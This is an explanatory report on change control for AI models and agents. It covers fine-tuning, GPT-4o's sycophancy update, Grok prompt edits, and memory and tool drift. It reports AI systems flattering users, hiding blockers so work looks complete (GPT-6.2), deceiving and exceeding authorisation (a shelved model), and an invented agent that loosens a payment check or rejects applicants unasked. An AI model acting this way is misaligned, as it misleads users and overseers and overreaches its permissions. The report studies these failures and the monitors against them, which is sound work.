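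The experiments cast doubt on part of the Commission's reasoning. For models with systemic risk, the Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above the compute threshold will change the risks. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. But nothing in the 6,000 coding examples would have led OpenAI to expect that a model fine-tuned on them would say it wanted to take over the world.

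The law leaves some room for a different approach, because the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model, and the one-third figure is only "indicative". The Commission could argue that a tiny fine-tune that removes the safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. However, the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers "specifically" when they exceed a third, so a modifier below that level could reasonably assume that it is not a provider.

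The present rules also treat the same change differently depending on who makes it. If a developer that has signed the Code of Practice fine-tunes its model in a way that materially changes the model's propensities, it has to complete a full risk assessment before release. A customer that makes the same change to a copy of the model does not have to. The original developer is supposed to take account of incidents that its customers report, but the harm may already have happened by then.

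Experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter have criticised a related compute threshold, the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they warn that it may soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the most advanced. They ask the Commission to explore thresholds based on other factors, including capabilities. For modifications, the fine-tuning experiments suggest instead that a compute threshold covers too few.

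Lowering the one-third threshold would not help much. A provider's ordinary duties cover documentation, copyright and training data, so a company could truthfully record that it had used 6,000 coding examples without testing the model on anything else. The duties for systemic risk include testing, but imposing all of them on everyone who fine-tunes a large model would be excessive, because most of the open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study never became consistently misaligned.

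A lighter duty to compare the model before and after fine-tuning would fit the evidence better. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that many safety tests measure a model at a single point, so they cannot separate the effects of fine-tuning from behaviour the model already had. Its benchmark measures the shift in eight behaviours and compares each harmful training set with a harmless one.

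Such a comparison could require only a small sample. If 6 per cent of a model's answers were misaligned and each answer were independent, a sample of 100 would have a 99.8 per cent chance of containing at least one misaligned answer. The same sample would probably miss misalignment that appeared only in rare contexts. The choice of test also matters, since only 5 of the 15 affected cases in Schreiber and Goldstein's coding experiments showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. Regulators would still have to decide which behaviours to include and how large a shift to allow.

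### When a small modification still brings high-risk duties

A company that stays below the compute threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr describes a company that builds a recruiting tool by sending job descriptions and CVs to a general-purpose system with a carefully written prompt. The company does no training, but the new purpose makes it the provider of a high-risk system. A fine-tune of any size can also be a substantial modification if the system is already high-risk.

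Suppose the energy company fine-tunes the model behind its refund assistant on 6,000 old replies to customers, some of them subtly wrong. The assistant is not high-risk, and neither the rules for general-purpose models nor those for high-risk systems require the company to check whether the assistant's behavior on other subjects has changed.

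## Chatbot updates that release checks missed

A developer that tests its updates can still miss a change in behaviour that it wasn't looking for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

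That account followed a shorter one from earlier the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributes the problem to a focus on short-term feedback. Both come from the company that made the mistake, but the later one is fairly credible because it includes the embarrassing admission that OpenAI had a warning before the release and overruled it.

### How training came to favour flattery

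GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness without changing its name. For each update, engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior.

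The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on users' approval give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the approval signals make up a share w of the total score, the flattering answer wins when:

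0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

This is true when w exceeds about 0.29. If one change gives approval 15 per cent of the weight, the candid answer still scores higher. The same is true of a second change of the same size if engineers test it alone. With both changes, approval has 30 per cent of the weight and training starts to reward flattery.

### The checks that GPT-4o passed

OpenAI tested the combined model, and the results of its automated tests, including those on behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release.

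The company then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two versions do with real users. The users seemed to like it, but such a test relies on thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage patterns, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings. The model would probably have done well whether its answers were better or only more flattering.

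Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had not told the testers to look for it. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The release checks therefore included no score for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because its figures were good, despite the testers' vague unease.

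### Where the control cycle failed

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

| Step | What OpenAI did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, but set no release test for it | Failed |
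| Do | Combined several changes and retrained the model | Produced a side effect that nobody intended |
| Check, before release | Ran automated tests, expert sessions and a user trial | Only some of the experts noticed anything |
| Act, before release | Launched despite the experts' doubts | Failed |
| Check, after release | Monitored use and feedback for two days | Worked, at users' expense |
| Act, after release | Edited the prompt, restored the old version and changed its release rules | Worked |

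The failure began in planning. The company had a written principle and a known risk, but it had not turned either into something a test could measure.

The later steps worked much faster than any audit could have. Still, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days of bad answers could reach many people. In the standards' terms, restoring the old version was a correction, and the change in release rules was the corrective action.

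### New rules for releases

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It would block a launch based on testers' judgement if necessary, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update proactively because it expected users to see little difference.

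The rule on testers' judgement matters most, because it can catch a fault that nobody has thought to measure. It can also produce false alarms. If ten testers each independently have a 10 per cent chance of disliking a good update, about 65 per cent of good updates will draw at least one objection. Someone has to decide which objections to take seriously, and OpenAI gave no threshold for that decision.

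Some evidence suggests that the new rules lasted. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate safety documents for incremental updates, including one dated 29 October 2026 for an update to GPT-6 Luna that did not change the model's name. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start to use it.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

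OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* that the model also showed what the company considered high levels of deception and did not check back with users for further directions.

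As with GPT-4o, the evidence was mixed, but this time the bad results decided the outcome. The two decisions aren't fully comparable, because an agent that exceeds its authority is a more obvious danger than a chatbot that flatters people, and OpenAI had tests for the first problem. Still, the case shows that a company's own checks can stop a commercially important product.

It is hard to tell how often release checks stop a bad model. The company confirmed the decision on the day the Wall Street Journal reported it, and a developer has no general duty to announce a model that it decides not to sell. Published incidents are therefore mostly failures, and counting them would make release checks look worse than they are. Counting only shelved models would make the checks look too good, because it would leave out the bad updates that got through.

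### Grok and the edited prompt

Retraining GPT-4o took many engineers and a release process, but one person can change a chatbot much faster by editing its system prompt, the instructions it is given. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited Grok's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in replies to posts about other subjects.

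xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies and values. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that someone had circumvented the "existing code review process for prompt changes". The company did not disclose who it was, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out.

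xAI required a review for prompt edits as well as for code, which made its change control stricter on paper than that of many companies. But an employee could evidently put an edit live without the review. xAI promised new checks to prevent this, a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

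Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see edits the company might not think worth announcing. This works only if the published prompts are the ones the bot is using, and readers still have to guess what effect a new sentence will have.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, when Grok briefly ignored certain sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. Any safeguards the company added afterwards did not prevent a similar change in May.

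In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, this time after xAI itself had edited the prompt. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI's published instructions had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that xAI reversed its prompt changes after the racist responses. xAI later apologised and attributed the behaviour to an update in the code that supplied the bot's instructions. The update had been live for 16 hours and did not change the underlying language model.

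A stricter approval process would have helped in February and May, but probably not in July, because a reviewer could have found the new instruction reasonable and approved it. To see the instruction's effect, xAI would have had to run the new prompt on a large set of posts, including hostile ones, and read the replies before release.

### Instructions that made a model more candid

Edited instructions can also improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. In two of its tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, so a user might believe the work was complete. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this fault under the name "Blocker Deception". OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially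 reduced these omissions.

This remedy is quick and cheap, but it is part of Codex, not the models. A company that calls GPT-6.2 Astra from its own software has to write and test similar instructions. If an engineer later cuts the instructions from the Codex prompt to save money, the omissions could return even though the model is the same. Change control for a prompt therefore has to record the reason for each instruction as well as its wording.

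### Measuring hosted models from outside

Customers and researchers can check for changes themselves by asking a hosted model the same questions at different times. The best-known early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The model's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent.

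Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The model's usual answer had changed, but its mathematical ability may have been poor throughout. Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and composites, and accuracy still fell, but by much less, from 84 to 51 per cent, which is about the level of guessing.

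The objection applies to the conclusion that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics, but the change could still matter to customers. In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The code was not necessarily worse, but a customer whose software ran the answers automatically would have had a broken product.

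Later work has tested whether the company that hosts a model is running the model it advertises. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin collected answers from 31 commercial services offering four Llama models and compared them with answers from Meta's published weights. The answers from 11 services differed by more than chance would explain. A service might have compressed the weights to save money or used different settings. This method needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra. They can compare its answers only with those they saved earlier.

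A hosted model's answers can change even if its supplier leaves the weights alone. In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic traced this to three faults in the systems that ran the models (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16 per cent in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. As with GPT-4o, users' complaints were better evidence than the supplier's tests, which missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

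A customer could do better than wait for complaints. Suppose the energy company sends its assistant 400 test messages a day in which a customer proposes something unwise, such as cancelling a direct debit to speed up a refund. In a normal month, the assistant endorses the idea in 10 per cent of its answers. If the answers are independent, Shewhart's control limits are:

10% ± 3 × √(0.10 × 0.90/400) = 10% ± 4.5%

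The company would investigate any day when the share was below 5.5 or above 14.5 per cent, and could expect roughly one false alarm a year. If the supplier changed the model overnight and the true share doubled to 20 per cent, the next day's result would be above the upper limit more than 99 times in 100. Daily testing costs money, and a person or program has to judge all 400 answers. The test also covers only one behaviour, which the company has to think of beforehand.

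Outside testers also need to know which version they have tested. Early reviewers of GPT-6.2 complained that the models got stuck in loops and gave up on tasks too soon. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, which he believed some reviewers had missed (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). He may be right, but late changes are also a problem for a developer's own tests, because a result from the previous week applies to the model as it was then. The developer has to rerun any test that the changes could affect in the few days left before launch.

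### What the standards would have required

ISO/IEC 42001 was available when OpenAI released its GPT-4o update in April 2025, but it would not have required OpenAI to test the update for sycophancy. OpenAI could have shown an auditor test results, a user trial, a release decision, monitoring and a rollback. With that evidence, a certified company could have released the same update and kept its certificate.

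An auditor would have had a stronger case against the planning. Staff had discussed the risk, and the company's own rules discouraged the behaviour, so a proper risk assessment should have included that risk. OpenAI would then have had to reduce the risk or document its decision to accept it, which might have led someone to ask for a test. But an organisation can accept a risk under the standard, and OpenAI could plausibly have done so for a model that seemed a little too friendly.

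EN 18286 did not exist yet and would not normally apply to a general chatbot. Even if it had applied, OpenAI could have met the testing clause in the October 2025 draft by setting a limit on wrong answers about health, which would not have addressed flattery.

The standards would have been more useful against unauthorised edits to Grok's prompt. Under ISO/IEC 42001, bypassing a required review is a nonconformity, so the company would have had to check that its remedy worked. After the May incident, an auditor could have cited the February one as evidence that the earlier remedy had failed. The July edit is closer to the GPT-4o case, since a company can properly approve an instruction and still test it on too few posts or the wrong ones.

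A standard could require developers to have at least one release test for each principle in their own published rules. This would demand more of them without listing every behaviour a chatbot might have. It would have exposed the gap in OpenAI's tests, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. But a company could meet this low minimum with a poor test, and the requirement would give companies a reason to publish fewer principles.

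## Agents: new tools, data and memory without a new version

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute and two security agencies, describes an agent as typically at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding runs the model in a loop:

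1. It sends the model the goal, the standing instructions, a list of tools and any relevant notes from earlier tasks.
2. The model plans its next step and requests a tool, such as a search of the company's documents.
3. The scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input.
4. The model reads the result, then requests another tool or finishes.
5. The agent saves notes for later tasks.

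An agent can repeat this loop dozens of times before a person looks at the result, and a mistake in one step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose 0.5 per cent of an agent's steps are wrong, and a change in its surroundings raises that to 1 per cent. If a task takes 20 independent steps, the share of tasks with at least one wrong step rises from about 10 per cent (1 − 0.995²⁰) to about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰).

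Like the energy company's refund assistant, an agent can change through its documents and tools while its model stays the same. It can also change through its notes, its permissions (what it may read, spend or delete) and any other agents that send it messages.

### One week in an accounts office

Suppose the energy company gives its accounts office an agent that reads invoices, searches company documents and drafts emails. The model stays on the same dated version all week, and nobody edits the system prompt. On Monday the agent passes 200 test tasks, and the company records the results as its baseline.

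On Tuesday the purchasing department uploads a new manual about suppliers. When the agent searches, the manual's passage on discounts for quick payment now ranks above an older instruction for staff to call a supplier before paying into a new bank account.

On Wednesday the IT department connects a payment tool with a limit of €5,000 per transfer. The tool's "full" confirmation setting holds any payment to a new account until a person has checked it, and the "quick" setting does not.

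By Thursday the agent has saved 300 notes. One records that the head of accounts hates queues and always takes the fastest option when she travels.

On Friday, a fraudulent email arrives with an invoice for €4,800 and purported new bank details for a supplier. The agent finds the passage on discounts, sets the confirmation to "quick" and pays the invoice. Four days earlier, the agent could only have drafted a reply.

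| Change | What the company's records contain | Who knows about it | What the records leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New manual | The file, its author and the date | Purchasing | That the manual changed what the agent finds |
| Payment tool | The request, the approval and the limit | IT and the head of accounts | Which documents and notes the agent had when IT tested the tool |
| Saved notes | Nothing, unless the company logs the agent's memory | Perhaps the person who was talking to the agent | That a remark about travel could affect a payment |

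Only the payment tool went through change control. An investigator would need to know which passages and notes the agent had in its context when it paid. Because an agent can rewrite its notes, the company has to log a copy of the passages and notes at each step, or at least at each payment.

### Safe documents and unsafe answers

The fraud is invented, but researchers have separately tested how documents, memory and tools change behaviour. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, studied document retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

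Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with documents, and gave many more unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, the share rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent, or from about 17 questions to about 510. Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of this, because 95 per cent of the sets of documents contained no harmful answer to the question. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models:

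| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

In one case, a model used a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. Models also added harmful material from their own training, even when the researchers told them to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training rarely covers summarising sources, so a model that would refuse a question on its own answers it when given relevant text. A single document was enough to change behaviour noticeably. Gemma's low figure with safe documents is misleading because the model used documents poorly and also refused 22 per cent of harmless questions.

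These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The experiment also compared models with and without documents, rather than with an old and a new collection, so it can't show how much difference one uploaded manual makes. But it shows that a safety test of the model alone is not a baseline for the agent. In the same experiment, hostile prompts that broke a model's safeguards without documents failed once documents were present. A company that tests only the bare model can therefore miss some of its agent's faults and report others that the agent doesn't have.

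### Memory that grows without an attacker

Counting an agent's mistakes month by month is an unreliable way to measure the effect of its memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Unsafe answers increased over time, but they also increased for an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

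The researchers therefore froze a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored. Besides the Enron mailboxes, they used two invented offices (a medical practice and a university registrar), each with about 4,000 interactions. None of the interactions was malicious.

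In the invented offices, the rate of unsafe answers caused by memory rose to between 30 and 50 per cent for designs that search widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent for a design that keeps only recent exchanges. The researchers had picked requests that caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. A random sample of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The trend also remained when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

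One failure began with two authorised emails, one giving an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other giving a colleague £25,000. The agent's memory summarised them as a severance range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Both emails were accurate, so a reviewer checking each one separately would have found nothing wrong.

The same study tested agents with access to a computer's files and commands, on the platforms OpenClaw and SecLaw. The researchers planted fake passwords, gave each agent 20 routine programming tasks, and varied the amount of harmless notes it had about other work, up to 20,000 tokens. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed passwords more often as their notes grew, and none flagged the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10 per cent on OpenClaw but reached 30 per cent on SecLaw.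 Those rates represent two and six tasks out of 20, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the rise across all seven combinations is harder to attribute to chance.

### Personal notes and tool settings

In the invented week, the head of accounts' travel habits affected a payment. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for this kind of failure on 105 professional tasks. In one scenario, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue, and its notes mention that the user skims novels. The tool offers a "quick" or a "comprehensive" check of the data, and the user's reading habits are no reason to choose the quick one.

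For each task, the researchers listed the critical settings and counted how many the models worsened. The models worsened 5 to 12 per cent of these settings when the personal notes were neutral, and 38 to 83 per cent when the notes were about impatience, thrift or a taste for risk.

The tasks were deliberately extreme, since an automated process had rewritten them repeatedly to make GPT-5.2 fail. Some of the effect came from shared words, such as "quick" in both the note and the setting. When Dabas and colleagues swapped notes between tasks so that the words no longer matched, the effect was 85 per cent of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent in GPT-5.4. The problem also persisted with three common programs for managing agents' memory, which often stored a personal preference as a general rule and dropped the circumstances in which it applied.

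The researchers then used a model to scan 6,062 real tools, and it flagged 608 as susceptible. They stress-tested a sample and could induce the fault in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. If those samples are typical, the scan missed more than 300 susceptible tools. In one example from the real tools, an agent switched a setting on the code-hosting service GitLab from private to public, exposing software covered by US medical privacy law.

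In the accounts office, IT would therefore have had to test the payment tool on Wednesday with the notes the agent had by then, because a test with an empty memory would have been a poor one. Notes saved afterwards could still have changed the result.

### Drift over long periods

There is less evidence on agents that run for months. *Agent Drift* (2026) argues that an agent's behaviour can degrade over long interactions without retraining, because its earlier output feeds into its later input. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns a clumsy workaround for a simple operation, saves it as the way to do the job, and so never finds a better one.

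*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number as an order-of-magnitude estimate. An office agent that handles 200 requests a day would reach it in five days. The true figure could be far higher or lower, because real requests may vary much more or less than simulated ones.

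### An approved update that disturbs a chain

Agents often rely on the output of other AI systems, so a change to one system can disrupt the others. Schnurr's hospital example shows the legal difficulty, even though it involves no agent. A planned update to the system that estimates surgical risk can disrupt the ward alarms. It can also affect intensive care bed allocation and discharge planning, because a fourth system uses the ward system's estimates to help with both.

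The ward system sets looser alarm limits for low-risk patients because nurses may stop responding if there are too many alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that the update moves 1,500 elderly patients a year from the high-risk class to the low-risk class, and 90 of them deteriorate after surgery. If the tight limits catch 95 per cent of these cases and the loose limits catch 80 per cent, the ward system will miss 18 cases instead of about 5. This can happen even if the first system has become more accurate, because its provider never tested the ward system's limits.

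None of the four systems has clearly had a substantial modification, so the AI Act does not clearly require anyone to reassess the combination. Schnurr also finds that the Act largely does not specify how companies along the chain should tell each other about changes. The Act requires written agreements between a provider and its suppliers, but these may not help because the hospital connected the products and the four vendors may have no contracts with one another.

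The hospital is best placed to find the fault because only it knows all the connections. It could hold back each update until it had run last month's patient data through the whole chain and compared the alarms. But elderly patients would get the less accurate risk scores in the meantime, and many hospitals lack the staff for such tests.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems address part of the problem. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the draft classifies several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system and each one's output influences decisions. The firm gives the example of agents that supply data to a decision-making system. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons welcomed this because it stops companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. But the hospital's systems were already high-risk, and treating them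 as one does not settle which of the four vendors, if any, has to reassess the whole after an update, or whether the hospital does.

This is even harder with an office agent than with the hospital, which can draw its chain on a sheet of paper. An agent that picks which tools and other agents to consult may create a different chain for every task.

### A high-risk use that nobody chose

Suppose a manager tells the accounts agent to clear her inbox, which contains 60 applications for a clerk's job. The agent compares the CVs, invites eight applicants to interview and sends refusals to the other 52. Selecting job applicants is a high-risk use under the AI Act, but nobody at the company decided to use the agent for recruitment.

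Article 25(1)(c) makes a company the provider if it changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr considers this rule a poor fit for agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The rule depends on somebody having changed the purpose, but here the manager gave an ordinary instruction and the agent worked out the rest.

One possible answer is to hold the employer responsible, because it gave the agent access to the inbox and permission to send mail. Almost every company with an email agent might then have to carry out a conformity assessment for a product it did not build.

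The duty to assess the agent could also fall on the company that supplies it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a supplier that advertises an agent for "any office task" without consistently excluding high-risk uses would have to assess it before release, particularly if such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A supplier that clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials would not have to, so the 52 rejected applicants would not benefit from such an assessment.

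A compromise would be to start the employer's duties when it learns what the agent has been doing and lets the agent continue. This would spare employers who are taken by surprise once, but it would also reward those who never look, so it would work only if employers also had to check the agent's logs.

Even when the responsible company is known, it may be unclear what to compare the agent with, because a general-purpose agent usually has no initial conformity assessment and therefore no assessed purpose or test results. The change may also be gradual. Schnurr describes human resources staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs and then begin to ask it for systematic comparisons of the candidates. The Act lets a provider treat a system as not high-risk if it only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk, although an authority can disagree. A new permission can invalidate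 the provider's argument immediately, for example by allowing an agent that could only summarise applications to reject applicants.

Schnurr asks the European Commission for guidance on these cases. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Tools and permissions as part of the approved configuration

A company can treat the agent's whole set-up as the product it approves. The baseline then lists the model version, tools, permissions, document collections and memory settings, and any addition requires approval. Schnurr's list of changes that could affect a high-risk system's compliance partly supports this approach, since it includes an agent's scaffolding, tools and data sources. GPT-5.4 behaved differently on OpenClaw and SecLaw, which is another reason to include the scaffolding in the baseline.

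Testing takes the most work, because tools can interact. For an agent with 12 tools, testing every pair takes 66 sets of tests, and a thirteenth tool adds 12 more. Testing each new pair with both the agent's current notes and an empty memory doubles those 12 sets to 24. Staff who need the tool today may instead connect it through a personal account, where nobody will test it.

Such a list can be complete and still miss the changes that matter, which is the strongest objection to it. Tuesday's manual went into an approved folder and Thursday's notes into an approved memory, so neither would have changed the list. The company could freeze the folder and the memory, but an office agent that can't read new documents or remember its users' work is not much use.

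### Limiting what an agent can reach

Limits on access do not depend on predicting how the agent will behave. If the energy company had fixed the confirmation setting at "full" in the payment software, where the agent could not change it, the fraud would have failed whatever the agent had read or remembered. The company could also give the agent a separate memory for each client, let it draft emails but not send them, or require a person to approve every payment to a new account.

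Restricting an agent makes it less useful. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found the least contamination in the design with the shortest memory, but they note that searching more widely and summarising more make an agent more useful. Approvals also take up the time the agent was supposed to save. If staff approve 200 payments a day and nearly all are fine, they will probably stop checking them carefully.

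Limits also fail when the agent needs to be able to take the harmful action. A programming agent may have good reason to make some projects public, so permissions that allow the proper use of that setting also allow the GitLab mistake. The agent that rejected 52 applicants used only its permission to send email. Narrow limits are still the easiest protection where a company can name the harm in advance, especially for payments and deletions, which are hard to undo.

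### Monitoring in operation

Of these remedies, only monitoring can detect a problem that nobody has connected with a change. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines a request and the retrieved notes before the agent answers. If it predicts trouble, the software can remove the suspect notes, answer without memory or send the request for checking. The monitor caught 97 per cent of unsafe cases in the medical office and 98 per cent in the registrar's office.

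The monitor also raised many false alarms. Judging by the published scores, roughly half its alarms were false in the medical office and about 60 per cent in the registrar's office. The test requests were chosen because they tend to cause trouble, so the proportion would be higher in ordinary work, where unsafe cases are rare. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a week, five of them would lead to unsafe answers, and the monitor flags all five along with 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Staff would then have about 105 alarms to check, about 100 of them false.

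*DriftGuard* (2026) compares paired runs to check whether a memory changes the agent's next action, such as its choice of tool, the tool's settings or the order of steps, and then whether it affects security or the result of the task. In the payment example, this could show that the agent chose "quick" only when the travel note was present. The extra runs use more computing power, and the company has to do them in a test copy so that the agent doesn't pay the invoice twice.

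The strongest objection is that gradual drift may produce no detectable anomaly at any single step, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns. A monitor that judges actions one at a time could pass all of them. A company can partly address this with the method used in the memory experiments. Each week, it would give the same 40 requests to two copies of the agent, one with its current memory and one with none, and plot the difference. This takes only 80 runs a week, but it can't detect kinds of harm that the 40 requests don't reveal.

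Monitoring also means reading what employees and customers write to the agent, so a company has to decide who may see the logs and for how long. Regulators still expect some of this monitoring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office told signatories of its code for general-purpose models that analysing how people use a model can form part of monitoring after release. One reason is that information about use complements pre-release tests.

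### Reassessment on events instead of dates

A yearly review would have come months too late for the accounts office. The company could instead reassess the agent whenever someone connects a tool, widens a permission, adds a document collection or lets another agent send it requests. Connecting the payment tool on Wednesday would then have triggered a reassessment, which, with Tuesday's manual in place, might have shown that the agent no longer found the rule about telephoning suppliers.

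Reassessing an agent after every change takes a lot of work when changes are frequent. If a company connects two tools a month and changes permissions every week, it would have to do about 75 reassessments a year for one agent. People who sign that many forms may stop thinking about them, so the company would need to keep most of the tests small and automatic.

Memory is the hardest case for this approach, because it grows a little with every task and no single note is an event that would trigger a retest. A company can instead repeat the tests after a set amount of activity, for instance every 1,000 tasks or every 5,000 tokens of new notes. No experiment has yet established the right interval. Until one does, it makes sense to also retest on fixed dates, in line with Schnurr's suggestion of periodic reassessment for small changes that add up.

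### Standards work on agents in 2026

In February 2026, NIST launched a programme to develop standards for agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also analyses gaps in existing standards, according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page.

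Identity matters for change control because a company can't record an agent's permissions properly if the agent logs in with an employee's account. Friday's payment would then appear in the bank's records as the clerk's own. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is part of a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain authorisation.

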